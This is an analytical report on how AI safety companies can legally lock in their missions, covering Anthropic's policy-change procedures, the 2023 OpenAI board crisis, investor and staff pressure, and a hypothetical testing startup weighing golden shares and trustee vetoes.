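### Locking the procedure and leaving the rules free

As a middle course, founders can keep the procedure for changing a safety rule fixed while leaving the rule itself open to revision. The RSP already contains parts of such a procedure.

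| Procedural lock | What it is for | What version 3.4 of the RSP requires |
|---|---|---|
| Public notice | Stops the company from changing a rule quietly | Publication on or before the day the change takes effect |
| Waiting period | Gives staff, customers and funders time to object | None |
| Written reasons | Lets outsiders judge whether the change is justified | A record of the differences, but not necessarily the reasons |
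| Outside review | Tests those reasons | Nothing for changes to the policy, only for some Risk Reports and for yearly compliance with procedures |
| Higher threshold for weakening | Makes it easier to add protection than to remove it | None |

Version 3.0 shows why the gaps matter. Anthropic announced it on the day it took effect, so nobody outside the company could comment on it while the old promise was still in force. Anthropic gave unusually full reasons, but the changes were hard to trace. Its page of current and past versions has marked-up comparisons for versions 3.1 to 3.3 but none for 3.0, which changed the most.

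Stelling and colleagues graded the safety frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria before version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework appeared. Anthropic scored highest, with only 34 percent, and the median was 18 percent. They also found that some companies had weakened commitments without clear justification, and argued that outsiders can't easily tell a sensible update from a retreat unless companies publish a log of changes and the reasons for them.

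The higher threshold for weakening a rule needs the most careful drafting. On a five-person board, three directors might be able to strengthen a rule, while weakening one would take four. Delaware law lets a company require this larger vote in its certificate of incorporation. If the requirement is only in the policy, three directors can delete it and then weaken the rule.

Someone also has to decide which changes count as weakening. In May 2026 Anthropic rewrote its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. The old threshold covered models that could "significantly help" capable teams make them, while the new one covers models that can replace scarce human experts. Anthropic described this as a better match for the danger it meant, but the new threshold looks harder to reach. A workable test is whether the new wording would allow anything the old wording forbade. If it would, the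 change counts as weakening and has to meet the higher threshold for such changes, however good the reasons for it.

The main drawback of making commitments hard to revise is that founders may promise less. Karnofsky says he would have pushed for a "far less ambitious" first policy had he known how people would react to later changes. One remedy is a trial period, in which a new rule lapses after a year unless the board confirms it. Only confirmed rules would get the extra protection against change. A waiting period for changes also needs an exception for emergencies. For example, the startup that found the hospital flaw could suspend its publication rule for 30 days, after which it would have to publish or defend the delay in writing.

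None of this would necessarily have saved Anthropic's pause. The supporters of version 3.0 had detailed reasons and about a year to persuade their colleagues, so they might have won a larger vote too. But a 60-day wait would have let critics point out before the decision that ambiguous thresholds didn't require Anthropic to abandon the pause. It would also have given the trustees a public argument to cite when the board consulted them.

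The invented startup's promise stayed the same while its business changed, so a procedure that begins only when someone proposes new wording would not have helped. Changes in the business should also trigger a review. For example, the company could require its directors to review the promise whenever a new line of work brings in a quarter of its revenue, and to publish their conclusion. The training contract would have triggered a review in its first month, when it brought in $200,000 and the safety tests brought in $50,000.

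## Whether legal structures withstand investors, staff and suppliers

A review clause can require the board to reconsider an old promise, but the directors still have to act on what they find. In the invented startup, that would have meant turning down a customer that soon provided 80 percent of the company's income.

People who design legal structures to protect a company's mission mostly assume that whoever has the votes decides, so trustees who elect most of the directors, or a charity that appoints all of them, should control the company. Critics think control belongs to whoever can withhold something the company needs, usually money, labor or computing power. Both sides can cite November 2023, when OpenAI's board used its clearest legal power by firing the chief executive, then gave way within five days.

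### From stockholders to superstakeholders

Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales's theory of amoral drift explains how a listed company can lose its social commitments even if many of its stockholders share them. Suppose a bidder offers $5 a share above the market price and plans to raise profits by ending the company's safety work. A stockholder with 100 shares would gain $500 by selling. She might be willing to give up $10,000 to prevent the harm, but if her shares have a one-in-100,000 chance of deciding the outcome, refusing to sell is worth only 10 cents to her. She therefore sells, as do most stockholders like her. Directors who fear such a bid may end the safety work themselves, and many already believe the law requires them to maximize the share price.

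Hart and Zingales suggest that founders write the commitment into the certificate of incorporation, give some shares extra votes, or install a board like a charitable foundation's. All of these take power from ordinary stockholders. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, the Harvard Law Review chapter, argues that OpenAI and Anthropic took the same approach, and that stockholders were the wrong people to guard against.

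The argument is that startups have little cash and can rarely borrow from banks, so they pay key staff, and sometimes suppliers, partly in shares. These staff and suppliers become superstakeholders, who want a higher share price, as stockholders do, but can also halt the company by leaving or cutting off a service. A lock that limits stockholders' votes does not reduce this power.

AI startups are unusually exposed to pressure from staff and suppliers. Employees paid only a salary tend to prefer a steady company, because they could lose their jobs if a gamble fails and would gain little if it succeeds. Shares give them a reason to gamble, and skilled AI developers can easily find other work if the gamble fails. AI companies also need enormous computing power, which few suppliers can provide. Altman once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut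 off its servers.

The theory is less convincing about whether superstakeholders will undermine a company's mission or defend it. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, which analyzed drone footage for the US military, and Google let the contract lapse. Staff who can threaten to leave can also use that power to defend a mission, so a safety company's hiring may matter as much as its share plan.

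### Five days at OpenAI

In November 2023 the six directors of OpenAI's nonprofit had full legal control of the business. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars but had no seat on the board. On November 17, four of the directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and removed him from the board. They were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and three outsiders, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. They said publicly that he had not been consistently candid with them.

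Microsoft soon announced that Altman would lead a new AI team there and promised jobs to all of OpenAI's employees. Nearly all of them signed a letter threatening to leave unless he came back. *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* puts the number at over 750 of about 770 employees, though it is a machine-written summary and so a weak source. Sutskever signed too. Hetzner and Ivanova (2023) reported in Fortune that by Monday he was saying he "deeply regrets" his part in the dismissal.

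Investors, led by Microsoft, pressed for Altman's return and a new board, according to Fortune (2023). Some considered writing down their OpenAI shares to zero. Altman was chief executive again five days after the dismissal, and D'Angelo was the only one of the four directors to keep his seat.

The employees had a lot of money at stake. OpenAI had been arranging for them to sell shares to investors led by Thrive Capital, a venture firm, and the Harvard Law Review chapter reports that investors began pulling out of such deals after the dismissal. The sale closed in February 2024 at a valuation of $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. (The chapter calls this a rise of nearly 300 percent, but it is about 176 percent.) Shares worth $1 million at the earlier valuation would have sold for about $2.8 million, but might have been worth nothing if the company had collapsed.

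Microsoft's offer made the threat to leave believable, because anyone who signed the letter had another job waiting. Microsoft may also have influenced who joined the new board. Gad Weiss's *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* (2026) quotes a 2024 complaint against OpenAI in which Elon Musk alleged, as a belief rather than from firsthand knowledge, that the new directors were "hand-picked by Mr. Altman and blessed by Microsoft".

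The staff's reasons for signing are less clear, and the chapter says it can only speculate about them. Sutskever testified that he signed to try to keep the company from being destroyed, according to CBS News' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman takes stand in court bout with Elon Musk* (2026), and he said in an earlier deposition that he hadn't worried about losing his own shares. He was not a typical employee, since he had voted to dismiss Altman. Others may have signed out of loyalty to Altman, fear for their work or pressure from colleagues. Their motives matter for any remedy, because giving employees fewer shares would do little to stop them from leaving out of loyalty.

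### A strong structure, badly used

Defenders of legal structure can reply that the board lost because it prepared poorly and explained almost nothing. Testimony in Musk's lawsuit gives this argument considerable support.

Toner testified that the directors acted on "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, not on a single cause. Such a pattern can justify dismissing a chief executive, but it is hard to explain to hundreds of anxious employees in a weekend. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, called the dismissal "amateur city" and said he "never got clarity" about Altman's lack of candor, according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster*, a report on the trial. Altman testified that he warned the directors that announcing his dismissal in a blog post would cause chaos, and that they told him it was too late to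 stop, according to the Verge's live trial coverage (Lopatto, 2026).

The board's choice of successor also went badly. It made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. She had supplied many of the screenshots in Sutskever's 52-page memo against Altman, but she testified that she had wanted Altman to stay and had pressed the board for a fuller justification, because OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). Toner complained that Murati had waited to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". The board had apparently relied on Murati's public support without confirming it, and within days it replaced her with an outsider, Emmett Shear.

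Some of the evidence was also secondhand. Sutskever admitted that he hadn't checked several of Murati's claims with the people involved, and said he had since learned how much firsthand knowledge matters. He thought the board had rushed because it was inexperienced. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that he had been weighing his concerns about Altman for about a year, so a sudden emergency doesn't seem to explain the rush.

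The directors had some reason to be secretive. Sutskever feared that if Altman learned of the discussions, he would find a way to make them disappear. Managers had also kept the board badly informed. According to Daily Journal, Toner testified that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media. The board's lack of information is a fault in the structure as well as in the preparation, since directors with no reliable source of information can't easily build a case against the person who runs the company.

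All these witnesses had reputations or money to protect, but people on both sides of the dispute agree that the board didn't explain itself well. This is probably why the staff united against it so quickly, but it doesn't explain why their unity was enough to win. If the board had explained itself better, perhaps 200 employees would have refused to sign the letter instead of about 20, but the board would still have faced a supplier that wanted Altman back and was offering jobs to everyone else.

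The directors also disagreed about whether OpenAI's mission justified letting the company be destroyed. Executives told them that this would happen if Altman didn't return, and that it would be inconsistent with the mission. Sutskever recalled Toner answering that it would be consistent. He thought she might be right in extreme circumstances, but definitely not in these.

### When a disinterested director should give in

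Weiss, a fellow at New York University's law school, argues that even a director who cares only about the public may have good reason to yield to an investor. In Weiss's example, such a director is in charge of a startup that is running out of cash. A safety feature would add 10 points to the new product's net value to society. The startup's investor doesn't care about that value and will withhold all further money unless the product goes on sale immediately, without the feature. If the company closes, the product is worth nothing to anyone.

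| Value to society without the feature | Value with the feature | Director's choice if free | Director's choice under the threat | Loss to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −15 | −5 | Don't release | Don't release | 0 |
| −5 | 5 | Release with the feature | Let the company close | 5 |
| 5 | 15 | Release with the feature | Release without it | 10 |

The director gives in only in the last row, where the product does some good even without the feature. But the threat also does the most damage there. A director who always refused would resist the investor, but would sometimes destroy a useful product. Weiss concludes that giving in needn't be a sign of corruption or insincerity.

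Disinterested directors may also make worse decisions. Founders have usually spent months or years on the exact problem, and an outsider who suspects their motives might block a safe product. Weiss thinks this risk depends on the technology. Anyone can see that a failure in a missile control system would be disastrous, but judging whether the system will fail takes technical skill. A music recommender's effect on culture is harder to understand than the product itself, so an outsider with experience of public policy may judge it better than the founders.

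### What an unusual structure costs

Weiss's second argument is that moving control and profit away from investors makes a startup weaker. Venture investors want a say over when a company is sold, and if a trustee has it instead, they will want to pay less per share or will invest elsewhere. Founders may put in less effort if someone can replace them on debatable safety grounds. Profit caps put off funds that need a few huge successes, and employees can get uncapped shares from a rival. Investors may look at dozens of companies for each one they fund, so unfamiliar paperwork alone can lose their attention.

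He doubts that caps would make investors more careful. A large technology company may invest mainly to get early access to a model or to sell computing power, and a cap on its profit from the shares affects neither. For an investor who does care about the share price, a cap reduces the reward for waiting, including waiting for safety work to pay off.

Weiss makes an exception for what he calls celebrity startups, because investors may accept almost any structure for a chance to back famous founders. Anthropic's early funding rounds were ten to twenty times the industry benchmark, so its later success doesn't contradict his argument. Its investors accepted a plan for a trust in 2021, and in 2026 the public bought a record amount of stock that carries less than half the votes. Less famous founders can't assume they would get similar terms. Even OpenAI had less bargaining power once it needed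 more money, as its 2024 funding condition shows.

The evidence from smaller companies is better for founders than he suggests, at least for the PBC form. Weiss cites a study that found 707 investments in Delaware PBCs from 2013 to 2019, roughly 1.4 percent of about 50,000 venture investments overall. This shows that PBCs were rare, but not that investors avoided them. If PBCs were also 1.4 percent of the startups looking for money, they did as well as other startups. Fulcrum Research's founder says its first investors didn't mind the form. Being a PBC also hasn't kept large investors away from Goodfire.

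Neither Apollo Research nor Luthien shows how investors would react if outside trustees could replace most of a small company's board. Apollo's mission director has one vote of three, and Luthien hasn't filled the seat meant for its outside guardian. Weiss expects weak versions of these structures to have few drawbacks because they have little effect. In a post for ECGI, a research network on corporate governance, he suggested that they may be better understood as publicity for a company's commitment to safety than as a way to enforce it.

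He also counts slower AI development as a loss to society, which many safety founders would dispute for the most advanced models. But his warning still applies to their own companies, because a testing startup can't do its work if it can't hire staff.

### Ways to reduce the pressure

A company can make what employees gain from a higher share price depend on whether it meets its safety goals. The Harvard Law Review chapter proposes performance share units, which pay out a varying number of shares, typically after three years. An engineer might receive 1,300 shares if the company met its goals and 600 if it didn't. A board that has drifted from the mission may be too lenient in judging whether the company met them, so the chapter suggests leaving that judgment to an outside body such as Anthropic's trust. Three years is also too short to capture harms that appear later, but a longer wait would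 deter recruits.

These units would probably not have helped in November 2023, because the staff thought OpenAI might collapse, and 1,300 shares in a collapsed company would be worth no more than 600.

Paying people more in cash and less in stock deals with the motive more directly, if the company can find the cash. The chapter proposes raising it through unusual kinds of debt. A corporate social responsibility bond doesn't have to be repaid if the company meets its social goals. Flexible low yield paper, or FLY paper, is low-interest debt that turns into shares if the founders abandon the mission. Suppose a startup borrows $500,000 on terms that give the lender 10 percent of the company if that happens. If the company is worth $10 million at that point, the other owners give up $1 million of stock to cancel a $500,000 debt. But according to the chapter, few investors would buy such debt,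 and founders would have to define abandonment precisely enough to cover a gradual pivot.

Staff who pledge shares to charity, as many at Anthropic have done, gain less personally from a high share price, but they can still leave together.

A second supplier helps only if the company can move its work there. Anthropic buys computing power from Amazon and Google, which makes it less dependent on either than OpenAI was on Microsoft in 2023. A small safety startup can usually rent the computing power it needs from several firms. It is more likely to depend on a single customer, or on an AI developer that lets it test unreleased models, and it may not be able to replace either quickly.

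Cash reserves reduce investors' power over a startup. Venture investors usually provide money in stages, so their power grows as the startup's cash runs out. If they refuse to invest again, other investors may take the refusal as a warning. The hypothetical startup had $3 million and was losing $200,000 a month. If its directors had decided never to let the balance fall below $1.2 million without a plan, they would have had to face the problem in month nine, with six months left to find other funding.

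That time can change the right decision in Weiss's example. In the last row of the table, the product is worth 15 with the safety feature and 5 without it. If the director refuses and has a one-in-two chance of finding another investor, the expected value of refusing is 7.5, compared with 5 for giving in. Refusing is better whenever the chance is above one in three, so a reserve only has to make a rescue reasonably likely. But a company short of money has to raise the reserve from the same investors it wants to be able to refuse.

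Preparing a successor takes the least effort and would have fixed the most obvious mistake at OpenAI. The successor needs to have seen the evidence, agreed to take the job and promised to defend the decision to the staff on the day. The board also needs to decide beforehand what to tell the company's main supplier. Telling more people makes a leak more likely, but OpenAI's directors kept their plan secret and still lost. Preparation helps less when investors backed a particular founder, because they may see little value in the company without that person.

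### What would decide between the two views

The events of November 2023 can't settle the argument, because OpenAI's board was badly prepared and the company depended heavily on its staff and Microsoft. In a fairer test, a board with firm legal control, a willing successor and a clear public reason connected to safety would make a decision that badly hurt the staff and the main supplier. A reversal forced within weeks by people without votes would support critics of these legal structures, while a decision still in force a year later would support their defenders, even if many employees had left.

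Such tests will be rare, because a board that expects to lose may avoid a confrontation. Smaller disputes provide some evidence. The chair of OpenAI's safety committee says it met no resistance when it delayed models, but those delays may not have hurt the business enough to provoke any.

Researchers could learn more by comparing companies whose boards have similar legal powers but which depend on investors, staff and suppliers to different degrees. It would support the critics if the boards of companies with ample cash and several suppliers turned down profitable but risky work much more often than the others. It would support the defenders if boards with strong legal control turned down such work about equally often, however dependent their companies were, and more often than boards without that control. This would require records of the offers boards refused, which companies seldom publish.

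## What a young company could put in place before its next pivot

Founders can't wait for researchers to collect those records. A company of a dozen people, with little money and perhaps no lawyer on staff, has to choose safeguards for its mission, and it can adopt some of them only while its founders still hold enough votes to pass them.

Larkmoor, a second invented company, plans ahead, unlike the startup in the earlier examples, which had only a promise on its website. Larkmoor has twelve employees and tests AI models for the companies that develop them. Each month it spends $250,000 and earns $50,000 from tests. It has just sold a fifth of its shares to a venture fund for $3 million. Over the next two years it will start selling monitoring software to businesses, then get an offer to build training tasks that make developers' models more capable, and finally get an offer from a developer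 to buy the company.

Larkmoor's founders considered six ways to hold the company to its mission. A broad purpose clause would commit it "to reduce the risks of AI to the public", while a narrow one would confine it to testing AI models for dangerous abilities. An outside trustee could hold a special share with a veto over listed acts. Larkmoor could promise the venture fund, in a side letter, not to do training work without the fund's consent. It could also publish a policy promising a public summary of every test, and set terms of sale that would bind any buyer of the company.

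| Lock | Monitoring software | Training tasks | Sale to a developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad purpose clause | Allows it | Probably allows it | Lets directors refuse a high price but doesn't make them |
| Narrow purpose clause | Blocks it until stockholders amend the clause | Blocks them | Does nothing if the buyer takes the shares |
| Special share | Does nothing, if the list is well drawn | Trustee can refuse | Trustee can refuse |
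| Side letter | Does nothing | Fund can refuse or waive | Usually ends with the sale |
| Published policy | Does nothing | Does nothing | Buyer can delete it |
| Terms of sale | Do nothing | Do nothing | Bind the buyer, if someone can sue |

The special share looks best because it applies to both dangerous changes and not to the harmless one. But that depends on what is on the trustee's list, and the lists that small companies already use would not have covered the training tasks.

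### Vetoes at two small companies

Those lists come from steward-ownership, a movement to keep a company's votes with the people who run it and to treat profit as a means to its purpose. Thomas (2022), in *Golden Shares and Social Enterprise*, found two US companies, both Delaware public benefit corporations, that used the movement's "golden share" model. Ziel makes clothing on demand, and Creative Action Network sells artists' designs. In both companies, insiders hold the ordinary votes, investors hold stock with almost no votes, and a foundation with no financial interest holds one golden share. The foundation can veto a sale or liquidation, a change to the stated public benefit, and changes to the rights of the stock.

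No court has ruled on the whole model, but Thomas expects Delaware courts to uphold the veto. It is less certain that they would uphold the ban on insiders selling voting stock to outsiders, or the requirement that the company buy back, for a nominal price, any stock sold that way. Larkmoor needs neither, since it can give its investors ordinary preferred stock and add only the special share.

A purpose trust could hold that share. Purpose US's *Understanding the Perpetual Purpose Trust* calls a company owned by such a trust the "gold standard" of steward-ownership in the United States, but a trust that owned all of Larkmoor would leave nothing for a venture fund to buy. A trust that holds only one share, as Anthropic's does, avoids this problem.

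Thomas's account of Etsy, the online market for handmade goods, suggests that a company can drift from its mission in ways that a veto over company sales and certificate changes would not prevent. After investors complained about slow growth in 2017, Etsy's board replaced its chief executive with a former eBay executive. The company disbanded the team that oversaw its social mission, and users complained that mass-produced goods had flooded the site. Its share price rose by more than 2,100 percent in about four years. A golden share might have reduced the pressure on Etsy, because the model gives investors no vote on directors. But the foundation could not have vetoed the mass-produced goods, because allowing them required neither a sale of the company nor a new certificate.

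### Four acts that need consent

Larkmoor's list, in plain words, could say that neither the company nor any business it controls may do the following without the trustee's written consent:

1. Supply anything that a customer may use to train an AI model, or let a customer use Larkmoor's tests for training. (A report of test results doesn't count.)
2. Sell the company or its main technology to a business that trains general-purpose AI models, or to any buyer that refuses to keep this list in force.
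3. License its technology to a business that has hired, or plans to hire, more than a quarter of Larkmoor's staff within a year.
4. Change the company's purpose, this list or the rights of the special share, including through a merger.

Small changes in wording can greatly affect which work needs consent. If the first item required consent "to train AI models", it would miss the second pivot, because Larkmoor would only sell the tasks and the developer would do the training. Requiring consent for "any new line of business" would cover the training tasks but also delay the monitoring software. Requiring it for "any work that could make a model more capable" would cover Larkmoor's original business, since a developer that fixes a fault found in testing ends up with a better model. A founder worried about dependence might require consent for any contract that brings in more than half of the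 company's income, but a new company's contract with its first customer would also need consent under that rule.

The first item does cover some useful work, such as tasks that teach an agent to report its own mistakes. This is less of a problem than it would be in a purpose clause, because the trustee can approve such work, and could approve the whole category in advance. The delay caused by a slightly long list is better than a list so short that the trustee has no say.

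There is also a legal reason to keep it short. Thomas doubts that a golden shareholder would owe the duties of a controlling stockholder, because it can block only major transactions and certain changes to the certificate. That argument would be weaker if Larkmoor's trustee had a veto over most customer contracts.

The trustee also has to know what the company is doing. The foundation behind Ziel's golden share belongs to Purpose, a network of nonprofits and investment companies that has promoted steward-ownership since 2015. Purpose says in its *FAQs* that it checks invitations to stockholder meetings, stockholder resolutions and annual accounts. Those papers would reveal a merger but probably not a training contract. Larkmoor's trustee would need a quarterly list of new customers and what each may use the product for.

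### Monitoring for a bank

The first pivot begins when a bank asks Larkmoor for software that monitors the bank's AI agents and raises an alarm when one misbehaves. The work uses the same skills as testing and may well do some good. Only the narrow purpose clause forbids it. The founders have enough votes to amend the clause, but the protective provisions probably require the fund's consent too. The founders would therefore have to pay a lawyer and ask their investor for a favor before taking on harmless work.

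The amendment could also weaken the clause. If the lawyer widens it to "testing, monitoring and related services", the phrase "related services" might later allow the training tasks.

Larkmoor's monitoring software records agents doing office work and marks where they went wrong. These records give the company something new to sell, since a developer could use them for training. Founders who drafted the list when the company only ran tests might not have thought of such records, so the first item covers "anything" instead of naming a product.

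### The training offer

By the time a developer asks for training tasks, Larkmoor earns $80,000 a month and has $850,000 left, enough for five months. The developer wants simulated office jobs with automatic grading and will pay $250,000 a month. Before any extra costs, Larkmoor would go from losing $170,000 a month to making a profit of $80,000.

The broad purpose clause probably won't stop the deal, because directors can argue that the money serves safety. The side letter probably won't stop it either, because the fund would rather sign a waiver than lose its $3 million.

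The trustee has no money at stake and can refuse. But a refusal would leave Larkmoor with enough income to support only about four of its twelve employees. The trustee might do better to consent with conditions, such as allowing only tasks that train agents to admit mistakes and ask for permission. The developer may not want those tasks, or may pay much less for them.

Suppose the trustee refuses and Larkmoor survives by cutting staff and selling monitoring to more banks. Its engineers spend all their time on the banks' requests, and the tests for developers lapse without anyone doing anything on the list. Thomas gives a similar example of a manufacturer that switches to cheaper, dirtier materials without needing a vote. Adding "stop testing" to the list wouldn't help much, because Larkmoor could keep offering tests and assign nobody to run them.

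Thomas proposes writing measurable targets into the company's governing documents. An outside expert would check the results if the company could afford one, and if it missed a target, investors could demand earlier repayment or vote in the next election of directors. For Larkmoor, a target might be to test six models a year. But its investors might welcome an end to the tests, so it would be safer to give the extra vote to the trustee, who could appoint one director until the company met the target again. Earlier repayment would be a bad penalty for a company that had stopped testing because it was short of cash.

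### The offer from a developer

A year later a developer offers $20 million for Larkmoor. The founders and staff would share $16 million and the fund would get $4 million. The directors may refuse on safety grounds because Larkmoor is a PBC, but most of them would be turning down money of their own. The trustee can refuse under the second item on the list. (Investors often have a drag-along right, which lets a majority force the other stockholders to join a sale, so the certificate should exempt the special share from it.)

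If the trustee is willing to consent, the terms of sale could include promises by the buyer to keep testing other developers' models, publish summaries, and keep the tests away from its own training teams. They could also give an outside nonprofit the right to sue the buyer if it breaks them. Yet rival developers probably wouldn't give a competitor's subsidiary access to their unreleased models, so Larkmoor could still lose most of its value as an independent tester even if the buyer kept every promise.

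It would be more useful for Larkmoor to give a nonprofit a permanent license to its tests before the sale closed. The nonprofit could then carry on the work independently, although the developer would pay less for technology it had to share. The arrangement could also cover the company's name. Thomas notes that the founder of the White Dog Café in Philadelphia licensed its name on condition that the licensee use renewable energy and buy fair-trade ingredients. If a nonprofit owned the Larkmoor name, a buyer that lowered the standard of the tests would have to sell them under another name.

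If the developer hires the staff and takes only a license, as Google proposed to do with Mechanize, the third item applies. The trustee can withhold the code but can't stop anyone from changing jobs.

### Prices and investors

Nobody seems to publish a price for drafting a special share, a safety side letter or terms of sale like these. The nearest figures are for a more complicated arrangement, trusts that own whole companies, and most come from weak sources.

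| Arrangement | Cost to set up | Yearly cost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden share held by Purpose's foundation | No published figure | What the company can afford | Purpose |
| Perpetual purpose trust | Up to about $30,000 | No published figure | Courier, a business magazine |
| Employee ownership trust | $50,000–80,000 | $10,000–20,000 | Zolidar, a vendor |
| Employee stock ownership plan | $150,000–500,000 for most deals | No published figure | NCEO, an employee-ownership group |

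The second figure comes from Courier's *Breaking down perpetual purpose trusts*, which is undated. The third comes from Zolidar's *How much does an Employee Ownership Trust cost*, which describes its ranges as planning figures, not quotes. The last row, from NCEO's *How much does setting up an ESOP cost?*, is there for comparison, because a startup doesn't need an ESOP to protect its mission.

A trust would cost up to $100,000 in its first year, going by Zolidar's range. After the venture fund invests, $100,000 is half a month of Larkmoor's losses, but before then it could be most of the founders' cash. A small safety nonprofit that agreed to hold the share could probably do it for less.

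Purpose may not be the right holder of the veto. Its foundation's charter requires it to veto any sale and any change that undermines the separation of votes from dividends, but Larkmoor's ordinary preferred stock would combine the two from the start. Purpose also has no obvious expertise in AI. No organization seems to offer a veto service for AI safety companies, but a funder could set one up cheaply. If five startups shared a trustee who cost $20,000 a year, each would pay $4,000.

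Model documents exist, but not for this exact purpose. Purpose Foundation's *Steward-ownership* (2021), a guidebook to legal frameworks, covers golden shares and purpose trusts, with case studies of the software company Sharetribe and the food wholesaler Organically Grown Company. Purpose also offers free templates and advises companies to have a lawyer or tax adviser review them. Founders can order copies of other companies' certificates from Delaware, including those of Ziel and Luthien. Luthien's certificate already lets an outside guardian choose a director.

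Investors' reactions seem to depend on how much they give up under the structure. Ziel's founder had co-founded Shapeways, a 3D-printing company that raised $46.3 million while she was there. She still struggled to find investors for Ziel, because they disliked having no votes and worried about their returns. Thomas counted three in about five years. Under one set of terms in the article, the company uses 30 percent of its after-tax earnings to buy back investors' stock at five times the original price. On those terms, Larkmoor would owe its fund $15 million and would need to average $5 million a year in after-tax earnings to pay it within ten years.

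Apollo Research, which has a milder structure, raised money more easily. It reserves one of its three board seats for a mission director, yet investors offered it more money than it wanted in its first round. The venture firm 50Y led the round, and the backers included the Safe Artificial Intelligence Fund. A veto over four listed acts takes more from investors than that board seat does, but much less than Ziel's structure did. There are no figures on how investors would respond to such a veto. They would most dislike the veto on a sale, so Larkmoor's list leaves them free to sell to a bank or a security company that keeps the list in force.

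There is some specialist funding for steward-owned companies, but not much. Purpose Ventures, which invests only in young steward-owned companies, manages about $20 million. Albert Wenger of Union Square Ventures, a well-known venture firm, gave Purpose a quotation for its website supporting more experiments with ownership, but that is not a promise to fund one.

### Which lock to adopt when

| Stage | What to adopt | Who has to agree |
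|---|---|---|
| Founding | PBC form with a broad purpose; the special share and its list; agreements that give the company its staff's inventions | The founders and the trustee |
| First funding | Side letter; money set aside for the trustee; investors' written acceptance of the list | The founders and the new investor |
| First large customer | A ban on using the product for training, in the standard contract; quarterly reports to the trustee | The customer |
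| Offer to buy | Terms of sale; a license for a nonprofit, if it doesn't have one already | The buyer, the board, the trustee and usually the investors |

The table leaves out the narrow purpose clause because the list has the same effect and is easier to change. The company can publish the policy at any time, since it costs almost nothing and the board can change it.

The founders' bargaining position usually weakens as cash runs short, because refusing an offer becomes riskier. Suppose it takes Larkmoor six months to find a new investor. With fifteen months of cash, it can turn down a fund that objects to the special share and look for another. With five months of cash, it would run out before it found one, and the fund will know this from the accounts. The fund can also improve its position by waiting. A customer that wants the ban on training removed has the same advantage.

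The first funding also makes the special share legally harder to create. Until then, the founders can create it by themselves in an afternoon. Afterward, they probably need the consent of an investor who bought shares when the company had no special share.

If several investors are competing for a fast-growing company, it can ask for more, but founders can't count on this. They have the most power over the future business early on, before they know much about it. They can create the share at the start with a short list, and ask the trustee and the board to review the list before each financing round.

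### How the veto can fail

A trustee can become too friendly with the company. If Larkmoor pays its trustee each year, the trustee has a reason to avoid a fight, and the company can threaten to stop paying. Setting aside $100,000 from the first funding would cover the trustee's fees for five years at the top of Zolidar's range. Duke University's *Business Succession Planning Using a Purpose Trust* (2023) describes another safeguard, a trust protector, as someone named in the trust document to watch the trustee. A small company could give this role to a safety researcher who owns no shares, along with the power to replace the trustee.

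The trustee can also shut down or raise its price. Thomas warns that if a golden shareholder closes and no other organization qualifies, the company may have to buy back the share, which would end the arrangement. Larkmoor's certificate should name two successors to the trustee.

It should also say what happens if the trustee doesn't answer. If silence counts as consent, nothing is blocked while the trustee is absent, but if it counts as refusal, Larkmoor could lose a good customer while the trustee is on vacation. One compromise is to give the trustee fifteen days to answer about a contract, after which the decision passes to the trust protector. A sale of the company can wait longer, so silence could count as refusal in that case.

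Deadlock is most likely over the first item. The directors may say that a product is only for testing, while the trustee suspects that the customer will train on it. An independent expert could decide within ten days whether the item applies, and the trustee would still decide whether to consent. Thomas points out that a holder that only has to block certain acts is easier to rely on than one that has to use judgment, because a change of staff can ruin that judgment. Larkmoor's trustee will sometimes have to judge technical questions, so this risk is greater than it was for a clothing company.

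Insolvency is worse, because the company may lose control of its technology altogether. Federal courts have sometimes refused to enforce a golden share that let its holder block a bankruptcy filing, so the list leaves bankruptcy out. Once a company is bankrupt, a court may let its code be sold to the highest bidder, who could well be the developer the trustee turned away. A license that a nonprofit already holds is the best protection, since it would probably survive the sale. Larkmoor could also lose its tests by borrowing against them. Thomas expects some investors in companies like Ziel to prefer secured loans, which give the lender first claim on the company's assets if it fails to repay. The lender could then take the tests and sell them to anyone.

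Finally, employees can leave and build training tasks at a new company. Agreements like the ones Luthien's founders signed would stop Larkmoor's staff from taking its code, but they would still know how to rewrite it. California, where many AI companies are based, doesn't enforce most promises not to compete with a former employer. If the trustee turned down the developer's offer of $250,000 a month, three of Larkmoor's engineers could resign and accept it through a new company.
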